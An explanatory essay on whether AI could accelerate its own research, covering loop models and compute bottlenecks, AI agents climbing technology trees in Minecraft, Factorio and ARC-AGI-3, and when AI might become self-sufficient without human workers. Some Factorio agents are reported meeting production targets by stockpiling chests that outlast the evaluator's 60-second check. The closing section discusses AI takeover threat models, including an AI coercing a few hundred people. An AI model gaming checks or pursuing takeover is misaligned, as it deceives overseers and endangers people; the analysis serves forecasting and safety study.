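They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into a single scale. On past trends, raising the index by one point takes about 15% more software efficiency. If r is 1, that gain takes about 15% more research. So each new point has to make research at least 15% more productive to keep progress from slowing.

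The best figure Cunningham and colleagues can find for the actual gain is about 9% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. In a later survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were very probably overestimating, so the true figure should be lower. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain its own acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

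This conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. If r were 1.89, as in the estimate for language models, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to writing much of the code. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those points added about 19%. On the other hand, someone who writes code four times as fast will not usually make four times as many discoveries. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, discussed the question in a note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They knew of many reasons why one might die out, but found overwhelming evidence for none of them.

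### The time round the loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, based on a comparison of how much a small gain in research ability raises later productivity and how much harder further progress becomes. Its threshold is one, like that of the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile. A company with enough staff and chips can make rapid progress even if the number is below one, and a loop that has only just passed one may look like ordinary progress for some time. A steep rise in test scores is therefore poor evidence of which side of the threshold AI research is on.

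As in the pile, the number alone does not determine the speed. Suppose it is 1.2, and developers need six months to turn a gain in research ability into a better successor. Even if they had unlimited staff, the effect of the gain would take at least

6 × ln 2 / ln 1.2 ≈ 23 months

to double. They could go faster only by shortening the six months or raising the number. The number can also fall below one again as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

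Burtsev also extends the calculation to several companies that learn from one another. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and a gain at either one also contributes 0.4 at the other, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. Hanson thought that information leaks would stop any one project from getting far ahead. Leaks could do that and still speed up the whole industry, even if no company could accelerate alone.

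In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains why a delay of this kind rules out the infinities in the basic model. The model lets improvements compound continuously, but in practice an improvement helps with research only after someone has built it into a working system. If each trip round the loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of trips fit into any finite period, and their finite gains can't add up to infinity. Capability can approach infinity at a definite date (a vertical asymptote) only if the time per trip falls towards zero fast enough.

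Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The faster computers make the researchers twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings there are, they never take more than four years in total. But if successive rounds of improvement took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time would grow without limit, and there would be no asymptote, however much each round achieved.

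Growth can also be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would still be finite on every future date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is considerably more likely than the kind with an asymptote, because he doubts that the time each cycle of improvement takes can fall close to zero. An AI can rewrite the tools and instructions around a model in seconds, but this improves only a small part of the system, and the gains probably run out quickly. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology might take decades.

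The correction means that growth never becomes infinite, but most of the danger may remain. In the earlier example with r at 1.25, the eleventh doubling takes three months. Suppose that developers cannot complete the loop in less time than that, and that each loop produces one doubling. The software then keeps doubling every three months. By that time it is a thousand times better than at the start, and it continues to improve 16-fold each year. Ord stresses that even if AI only made research ten times faster, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

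He expects any explosion to have several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced slow human work, continue at a fast but steady rate once each cycle of improvement could not get any shorter, and level off as the software approached some limit. That limit might be well below the best possible intelligence, since a lack of suitable training data or the design of existing chips could stop progress earlier.

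### More researchers or better ones

In the basic model, enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks.

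A software intelligence explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, more AI systems can do research, but they will eventually have to wait for people to do the tasks AI can't. If only capability improves quickly, the same limited amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

The first of these limits can be severe. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even an unlimited amount of AI labour can raise research output to at most

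(1 / (1 − α))^(1 / (1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. Here σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is zero, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law, so research goes at most twice as fast when AI can do half the tasks and ten times as fast when it can do 90% of them. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the limits are about sixfold and 370-fold. The last few tasks therefore make an enormous difference.

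Nobody has published a full list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimated capability indirectly. He used METR's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that an AI completes 50% of the time. This has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He assumed that research tasks vary in length as the longer tasks in METR's tests do. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He counted only the 46% of growth in the horizon that came from better software, because the rest would not have happened on fixed hardware.

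Both returns have to exceed one. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, as shown in the table above. Both returns exceeded one in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew inputs at random from their plausible ranges. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, since the inputs are poor and come from different periods. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier obstacle, because it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Accurate data on how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

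The estimate for capability seems to rest on bolder assumptions, even though it is further from the threshold. METR's tests mostly consist of well-defined work on a computer, and an AI could do very long tasks of this kind without being any good at choosing a research question. Ord makes the related point that an infinite time horizon, which is possible in theory, would only mean that the AI never failed at the kinds of task in the tests.

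Tadepalli's model also assumes that some tasks are always reserved for people, so it cannot describe research done entirely by AI. It treats an AI with better judgement than any human scientist only as a more efficient worker. It includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the computing power they need for experiments.

### Chips for experiments

People have long argued that hardware would stop an AI from improving itself. In *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), Sebastian Benthall argued that there are strict limits to how much a program can improve its predictions by rewriting itself, and that it would soon need more data and hardware. This argument now looks too sweeping, because AI developers have since learned to do much more with the same computing power. But many economists take a later, narrower version of it seriously.

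Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, and most ideas fail. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final training runs took only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments. A million AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips could propose far more experiments than the chips could run, and running those systems would also use some of the chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

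How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose thought and experiments are equally important at the start, and AI then supplies a thousand times as much thought while the number of experiments stays the same. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises about 266-fold. If it is 1, output rises about 32-fold. If it is 0.5, output only doubles, and if it is 0, output does not rise at all.

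Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well chips and researchers substitute for each other from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changes in relative prices between 2014 and 2024. If companies use far more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper compared with salaries, the two are probably good substitutes. If the ratio hardly changes, more of one is probably of little use without more of the other.

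They got very different answers from two versions of their model. One suggested that researchers and computing power can replace each other fairly easily, so a shortage of chips need not stop an explosion. The other suggested that they can hardly replace each other at all. The versions differ in what counts as a useful experiment. If experiments of a fixed size are good enough, companies can run far more of them than they could ten years ago. If experiments have to keep pace with the size of the largest models, much of the growth in computing power has gone into making each one bigger. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair, because four companies are a very small sample and nearly everything about the industry changed during those ten years.

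It is unclear how much a fixed stock of chips would limit AI research. More efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments, and better researchers may need fewer experiments, for the same reasons as in laboratory science. But the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that many of the best ideas show their value only in large models, so small experiments could easily miss them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could settle much of this question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, and how much faster with twice the chips.

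Factors other than experiments may also limit progress. If half of a company's computing costs come from a process that AI can't improve, the total can fall by at most half. Some parts of the work also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows as the parts that AI can't improve become the main constraint. Data may be another limit, as some researchers think that most of the gains credited to algorithms actually came from better training data. AI may be able to help by designing new training exercises.

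### What the companies report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Tadepalli describes how Anthropic divided its research and development into 378 task categories, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

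Even an accurate estimate of AI's share of the work would be a poor guide to the pace of research. If AI could do a quarter of the tasks without help, then by Tadepalli's formula even unlimited AI labour would make research only about twice as productive. At 80% of the tasks, the limit would be about 60-fold. A company's overall pace could therefore change little for a long time, even as AI's share of the work grew rapidly, and then change a great deal quite suddenly.

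Anthropic and OpenAI have reported that using AI speeds up their research. However, as Tadepalli notes, they publish different statistics, and it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter most for predicting an intelligence explosion.

Some of the figures are also hard to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the extra lines may not be worth much. They also cite Anthropic's test of whether Claude made better research decisions than its human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from the previous year. This test comes closer to measuring the judgement an automated researcher would need, though here too the company was evaluating its own product.

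To measure the loop directly, companies would need to measure how much each new model speeds up research compared with the previous one, and publish how much computing power they use for AI researchers, experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues ask for all of these, and Ord would like regulators to consider requiring companies to report how long each cycle of the loop takes. Without such data, forecasts remain far apart. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029, while practised forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a different event, an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, at 60%.

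Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. The loop needs AI that is good at finding better algorithms, and a computer can often check quickly whether a new algorithm works. Cunningham and colleagues think that a rapid acceleration is more likely in such easily checked work, including programming and mathematics, than across the whole economy. An AI could then become superhuman at making AI training more efficient while still being bad at managing a steelworks. But the gains could quickly spread to almost all kinds of work if one of the new algorithms let an AI learn an unfamiliar job from little experience.

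## AI agents that build technology in game worlds

Some video games start players with raw materials and let them work up to advanced tools. These games are the closest thing to a direct test of the cascade argument, because researchers can give an AI agent a few simple actions and see which tools it manages to make. They can also repeat the test with a different agent or different knowledge, which nobody can do with human history.

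Many of these tests use Minecraft, whose world is made of blocks that players can dig up and turn into other things. A player chops a tree into logs, turns the logs into planks and sticks, and builds a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can dig stone, which is used to make a stone pickaxe that can dig iron ore. A furnace smelts the ore into ingots for an iron pickaxe, which can dig the rare diamonds found deep underground. Players can't skip a step. For example, digging iron ore with a wooden pickaxe yields nothing. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond.

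### Two routes to a diamond

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built *Voyager* by connecting Minecraft to GPT-4, a language model that had already learned a great deal about the game from text on the internet. They did not train the model further. In each round, GPT-4 wrote a short program to carry out a task, such as making a stone shovel, and revised it in response to error messages. A separate copy of GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete. If it was, the program was added to a library for later programs to use, and GPT-4 proposed a slightly harder task.

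Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Their system, DreamerV3, began with no knowledge of Minecraft and never saw a recording of anyone playing it. It learned to predict the results of its possible actions, and trained on these predictions as well as on play in the game. The researchers used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games and the control of simulated robots, though a separate agent had to learn each task from scratch.

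| | Voyager | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | Text from the internet, including text about Minecraft | None about Minecraft |
| What it observed | Written descriptions of its surroundings and possessions | A picture of 64 by 64 pixels, a list of possessions and its health |
| Actions | Programs that called ready-made functions for moving, digging and crafting | Basic movements, with single-step crafting and easier digging |
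| Amount of play | Up to 160 rounds of prompting | 100 million steps, or about 58 days at 20 steps a second |
| Result | Iron tools in 3 of 3 runs, after 21 rounds on average; a diamond tool in 1 of 3, after 102 rounds | All 10 agents found a diamond at some point |

(Hafner and colleagues describe the 100 million steps as about 100 days of play, but at 20 steps a second they would take 58 days.) Each DreamerV3 agent played in 64 worlds at once, so its training took only nine days on a single chip. The table also makes the agents look much more reliable than they were. At the end of training, they found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes, each of which lasted until the player died or 30 minutes had passed.

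### Knowledge, actions and learning

Inherited knowledge explains only part of Voyager's advantage of about 58 days of practice, because Voyager also had much better actuators. GPT-4 did not have to discover that a furnace turns ore into iron, because people had already written it down. That knowledge was part of its technological base, just as the furnace was. But Hafner and colleagues point out that Voyager's ready-made functions came from software that programmers had written specially for Minecraft. Without such functions, an agent that knew every recipe would still have to learn how to walk, and would take much longer to make an iron pickaxe.

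DreamerV3 also had some help. In each episode, the researchers rewarded it the first time it obtained each of twelve items, from a log to the diamond, which guided it through the earlier steps. With a reward only for the diamond, an agent would have had to complete all those steps by luck before it received any sign that they were useful. The people who first smelted metal had no such list to follow, so even DreamerV3 was not quite the unaided mind of the cascade argument.

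Comparisons within each study separate these influences better. DreamerV3 got further than three other learning methods that Hafner and colleagues gave the same actions, rewards and number of steps. It scored 9.1 on average, with one point for each of twelve items, while the others scored 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1. None of the others found a diamond.

Wang and colleagues tested whether inherited skills help an agent. They gave AutoGPT, a simpler agent that also used GPT-4, four tasks in a new world, such as making a compass. It failed all twelve attempts on its own, but succeeded in four of twelve when it could use the library of programs that Voyager had built. Voyager itself succeeded in eleven of twelve attempts without the library and in all twelve with it, in fewer rounds. These numbers are small, but the model and the basic actions stayed the same, so AutoGPT's improvement probably came from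 skills it had not developed itself.

Voyager's progress also depended heavily on which tasks it tried next. When Wang and colleagues chose tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 choose them, Voyager discovered 93% fewer items, partly because it attempted things before it had the means to do them. GPT-4 was sometimes wrong about the game, proposing a copper sword, which the game did not have, or trying to use cobblestone as fuel.

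These results suggest that the missing knowledge slowed progress in Minecraft but did not prevent it. This mildly supports the cascade argument, though DreamerV3 was given rewards and had only twelve steps to complete. Its successor, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned from a recorded Minecraft dataset, and a sequence of prompts guided it through the intermediate tasks to diamonds. Researchers interested in performance have little reason to make an agent start from nothing if they can avoid it.

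### Building a factory

Factorio is a game about industry. Players arrive in a world with ore, coal and water, and their aim is to build a rocket. Making everything by hand soon becomes too slow, so they build machines that supply other machines. Even basic electronic circuits need more than ten machines working together, and a single rocket component needs more than sixty. Research into better technology also gets more expensive. The cost of research tier N is approximately

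C(N) = 1000 × 2^(N − 1).

In Factorio, the first tier takes 1,000 units of resources and the tenth takes 512,000. A factory has to double its output with each tier to finish the next one in the same time. Productivity in AI research also has to rise to keep up with increasing difficulty, but Factorio's designers chose the numbers so that players could win.

*Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) adapts the game Factorio for language models. An agent writes a Python program that can use ten functions to observe the world and thirteen to change it, then reads the results and any error messages. In "lab-play", the agent starts with all the machines it needs and all research complete, and has to build a production line that makes, for example, 16 plastic bars in a minute. These tasks therefore test whether an agent can use technology that someone else has provided.

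The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 7 of the 24 tasks and succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts. GPT-4o managed 16.6%, and the weakest model tested managed about 5%. (The version that Hopkins and colleagues later published at the NeurIPS conference has 33 tasks.)

In "open-play", agents had to build the largest factory they could in 5,000 steps. Hopkins and colleagues scored them by the value of everything they produced. Claude's median score was about 293,000, compared with about 55,000 for Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta. Claude made far more than Llama, but the two could make a similar range of things. Claude reached 28 milestones, such as making a new type of item, and Llama reached 26.

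Claude was also the only model that consistently invested in research. It unlocked electric mining drills after about 3,000 steps, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. This looks like a small cascade, in which a factory's output goes into research that improves the factory, but the rise is weak evidence that growth was speeding up. If the score adds up all production since the start, a factory that kept to its earlier average rate would have gained at least as much over the remaining 2,000 steps. No model automated the manufacture of complex products such as circuits.

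The failures came mostly from poor planning, layout and debugging rather than missing recipes. Gemini 2.0 made more than 300 wooden chests by hand over 100 steps, with no apparent plan for them. Models often put machines too close together to connect. When a factory stopped working, they tended to check each machine separately without checking the overall layout, and they sometimes broke parts that had been working. GPT-4o once repeated the same mistake for 78 steps in a row and got the same error message each time.

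This supports the critics' view that written knowledge is not enough to run a complicated system. The interface may also have hurt the models' performance, since people normally play Factorio by looking at a screen. Hopkins and colleagues did better than the models in the same amount of game time, but they did not test other people, and they were unsure whether a person could launch a rocket in a reasonable time by writing programs alone.

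### Undoing mistakes and dividing the work

A later version of the environment showed that agents can do better when they are able to undo mistakes. The Factorio Learning Environment's *Multi-Agent Factorio*, a set of release notes from May 2025, describes a system that reverses the effects of a failed program and lets the agent try again. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 21.9% to 28.1%, almost as high as the 29.1% that its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved without it. Builders of real factories usually can't undo a mistake so completely.

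The same release let several agents work in one factory, where they could message each other and take on different jobs. Even though they took turns, they often failed to account for what the others had done, which caused new kinds of error that were hard to fix. Karnofsky's population of millions of AI copies would face the same problem on a far larger scale, though more capable agents may coordinate better.

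*Factory-simulator* (2026) offers a more controlled way to study the division of labour, because researchers can change how a group of agents is organised and what each agent knows while keeping the factory the same. The paper cites supply-chain experiments by Jannelli and colleagues in which the arrangement that best prevented large swings in orders was not the cheapest. The simulator's agents manage an existing factory and do not develop new technology, so it can test how well copies of an AI would cooperate but not how far they could advance technology.

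By September 2025, models had begun to succeed at the harder half of the Factorio tasks, some of which involve more than a dozen ingredients. However, the release notes for version 0.3 of the *Factorio Learning Environment* say that many agents met the target by carrying materials by hand or stockpiling them in chests. The evaluators left each factory alone for 60 seconds before measuring its output, but a full chest can keep a machine supplied for that long. The notes concluded that the models were still "shockingly bad at playing Factorio" by human standards. About 23% of Claude Opus 4.1's programs produced errors, compared with 25% of GPT-5's and 41% of Grok 4's.

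AI companies have since released much more capable models, so these results are a poor guide to what AI could do in the game in late 2026. They are better evidence of which skills lagged. Claude Opus 4.1 made no Python syntax mistakes, and nearly all of its errors came from losing track of the factory's state.

### Learning without instructions

In all these experiments, either the agent knew something about the game in advance or its rewards guided it. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing whether an AI can learn something wholly unfamiliar. It was created by ARC Prize, a foundation François Chollet helped start, and consists of small turn-based games without instructions. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The games rely only on basic concepts that nearly everyone has, such as the idea of an object. The score depends partly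 on how many actions a player needs compared with people new to the games.

People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two newer models. But Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

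ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for Astra, but this is not comparable with the earlier results because it was obtained with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the game. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's standard harness treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The harness used for the 99.9% score preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its own models. A comparison with the March score therefore can't separate the effect of a better model from that of better memory.

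With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness and 96.7% on the one with better memory. The second score was also higher than Astra's score on the standard harness with the most reasoning effort. Writing gave people a similar advantage, though it preserves knowledge for generations rather than for one game.

A result on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* is another sign of how much the harness matters. In July 2026, before Astra came out, Tycho's developers reported that their system scored 100% on the public games. Tycho's main model can pass a tested description of a game's rules to another component, which does the planning. But the score was self-reported, and developers can study the public games in advance.

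Astra's efficiency bears more directly on how quickly an AI could learn about the world. With the better memory and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it eventually solved. The result supports the idea that a more capable mind could learn from fewer experiments, at least in simple worlds. Astra used a lot of computation to save those actions, and that test run cost about $17,000. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collected recordings of people thinking aloud as they played, which may help show whether humans learn the rules in a similar way.

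In another setup, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols, and used another to compare its predictions with what happened. These tools helped it make further progress, whereas most models in the Factorio tests of 2025 rarely wrote functions they could reuse. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools.

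### What the games leave out

Games can show that a particular agent is able to climb a technology tree, but their designers have already made sure that there is one to climb. Hopkins and colleagues checked that each step towards a Factorio rocket was achievable from the one before. The second step of the cascade argument is that something similar is true of the real world, and success in a game where such a path is guaranteed can't be evidence for that.

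The rules of these worlds are also simple and consistent. The same ingredients always make the same pickaxe, and a failed attempt often produces an explanation. When Voyager could not make a piece of iron armour, it received a message that it needed seven more ingots. Burke and Wills got no such explanation when eating nardoo made them ill. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where players get no explanations, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal.

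Games also remove much of the practical skill that real manufacturing requires. A Factorio agent can place a furnace or connect two machines with a single command, whereas a metalworker may need years of practice to recognise when a melt is ready. An agent that learned only from text would lack this tacit knowledge. Mistakes do less damage in a game, where DreamerV3 began another episode after its character died.

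Most of these tests involve no rivals either. Agents in Factorio could compete for the same ore, but Hopkins and colleagues tested one at a time. Their results therefore have little bearing on whether an agent that gained a technological lead could keep it or use it to dominate others.

Finally, the games make maintenance very easy. Minecraft's pickaxes wear out, but a player can replace an iron one with three ingots and two sticks. Factorio's machines never wear out, so a working production line can run as long as it has materials and power. A real production line needs a steady supply of bearings, seals, lubricants and electronic parts, most of which come from other factories that also have to replace worn parts.

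## A machine economy without human workers

A data centre can't run unattended for long. People replace its failed parts, run the power stations that supply it, and make the chips that will eventually replace its current ones. As long as AI needs this work done by people, even a very capable AI depends on them, and one that killed everyone would probably shut down soon afterwards.

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed the end of this dependence as a milestone. She calls AI systems self-sufficient if they, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". She thinks "artificial general intelligence" has become too vague to forecast, since some people believe it already exists.

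Cotra's definition covers what people have built as well as what AI can do. An AI might be able to maintain a power grid but have no robots to do it with, because its owners still pay people for that work. Cotra sees this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

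The AIs would need robots to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, but they would later need more hardware. They would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations. To keep growing after that, they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and perhaps protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. No AI can do anything like this today, but Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

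The journalist Timothy B. Lee took a very different view in Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*. He put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

### Closure

In 1980, a NASA summer study considered a smaller version of the problem. The team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon, which would expand and build copies of itself from local rock and soil. Human workers would be expensive and in danger there, so the factory would have to run with very little human help. The proposal appeared in the chapter *Replicating systems concepts* of Freitas and Gilbreath's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982).

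The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that follows instructions on a tape to build a second body, and then copies the tape without having to understand it. This design already answered the objection, which some people still raise, that a machine can't copy itself because it would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. But von Neumann placed his machine in a "sea" of ready-made parts, which makes reproduction much easier. Freitas and Gilbreath give the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete.

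The difficulty therefore depends on how much the machine has to make for itself. The closure of a self-reproducing industrial system is the share of its own parts and materials that it can make. A fully closed system needs only raw materials and energy from outside.

A factory with 99% closure can grow much more slowly than one with 100% closure if its imports are limited. Suppose the 100-ton factory can build a copy of itself in a year, but one ton of each copy consists of computer chips and precision bearings from Earth. If one ton of these arrives each year, the factory weighs 200 tons after the first year. It could then build another 200 tons in the second year, but it has enough chips and bearings for only 100. It keeps adding 100 tons a year and weighs 1,100 tons after ten years. A fully closed factory would have doubled every year and would weigh 102,400 tons.

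In general, if a system has closure c and receives M tons of imports a year, the most it can add in a year is

M / (1 − c).

Raising closure from 99% to 99.9% makes this limit ten times higher, but growth still depends on the imports. Wear limits growth further. If everything in the factory lasts 20 years, the factory stops growing at 2,000 tons, because it then needs all its imports for replacements.

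The NASA team planned to approach full closure gradually. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and then assemble other products. Next it would receive only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so it would have to make the parts, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In the last phase it would receive only ores and soil. The team expected this phase to be the hardest, because the factory would also need to produce every alloy and chemical it used. Proving rigorously that the factory could make all its own parts would require a list of every part, down to the screws and washers.

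Industry on Earth already makes all its own parts, so it has complete closure if people count as part of the system. Otherwise, it has to import their labour. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about how hard it would be to replace the last of that labour.

### Robot brains and robot bodies

Companies already make humanoid robots, but Cotra accepts that they aren't very useful yet. She thinks this is mainly because their brains are inadequate, as she believes was true of self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots far more useful. Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing.

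One way to tell which of them is right is to let a person control the robot. If the person can do the job, the robot's body must be good enough for it. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have used remote-controlled machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mention a surgical robot that can peel a quail's egg without damaging the membrane inside.

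These examples support Cotra's claim that machines can do skilled physical work, but they are weaker evidence that machines can do it cheaply. People mostly use remote manipulators where nobody can safely go, and a surgical robot can cost more than a million dollars. A person at the controls also has a lifetime of experience with touch, which an AI would have to acquire some other way. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that we lack sensors that could record what a human hand feels, and so lack the data to train an AI to use touch. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to detect what their cameras miss.

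New factories may not need robots with such good hands. Binder suggests mounting tools directly on robot arms, and Lee agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do a lot if people redesigned other machines to suit them. But an AI that took over existing mines and chip factories would inherit equipment designed for human fingers.

By August 2026, according to Binder, AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could give high-level instructions to robot arms, drones and robot dogs. Unitree sold a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse had compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. The length of time a robot can work in an unfamiliar place before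 it needs help would be better evidence of how close robots are to replacing workers, but demonstrations and prices don't show this.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Cotra thinks companies make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and she uses 10,000 as a rough figure. If production doubled every year from there, it would pass 10 million a year after ten years and reach 100 million after about 13. The world now makes roughly that many cars and trucks each year.

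Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to between 100 million and a billion robots. This fits Cotra's growth rate quite well, since yearly doubling would produce 100 million robots after about 12 years and a billion after about 16. They disagree more about the starting point. The doubling has already begun if today's humanoids count, but Lee thinks they don't, because no existing robot comes close to a person's abilities, durability and cost. They also disagree about how many robots are necessary. Cotra talks of millions of bodies, and ten years of doubling would produce about 20 million.

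All these totals assume that the robots keep working. Lee points out that a human body can work for decades and heals after a cut. He imagines a robot that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. If every robot lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would take more than five billion new ones a year. If production doubled every year, it would take about 19 years to reach that level. Repairs would reduce the number of new robots needed, but other robots would have to do the repairs and make the spare motors.

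Reliability also determines whether anyone will buy the robots. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. If it broke for good after one week, it would have saved only about $5,000. Lee's favourite example is Starship, a company whose boxy, wheeled robots deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. They already seemed to work well when he visited six years earlier, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He isn't sure why, but suspects that maintenance costs and low profit margins were major reasons.

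Starship's delivery robots are a good reason not to assume that a working machine will spread quickly, but they may be a poor guide to robots that can do many different jobs. A delivery robot competes with cheap labour for small fees. A robot that could also build other robots would be worth far more to its owner, and more people would be willing to pay for its repairs.

### The people who would still be needed

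AI could need far fewer people long before it could do without them entirely. Cotra describes a population of AIs that depends on a thousand unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AIs' instructions. Lee agrees that people could in theory serve an AI in this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but thinks it would take tens of millions of people.

His reason is more about geography than the total amount of work. Someone has to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors to connect cables, and free a jammed machine at a mine in Chile. Even if robots do 99% of the work at each place, somebody has to be there for the remaining 1%. Suppose an AI's supply chain includes 50,000 mines, factories, ports and substations, and each needs two people on site at all times. With four shifts, that comes to 400,000 people, even if most of them have almost nothing to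 do.

Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, work out which steps still need humans, and track how the number changes. The number matters for her main concern, AI takeover. An AI that needed ten million workers would have to keep much of society functioning. If it needed only a few hundred, it might find enough volunteers or coerce enough people.

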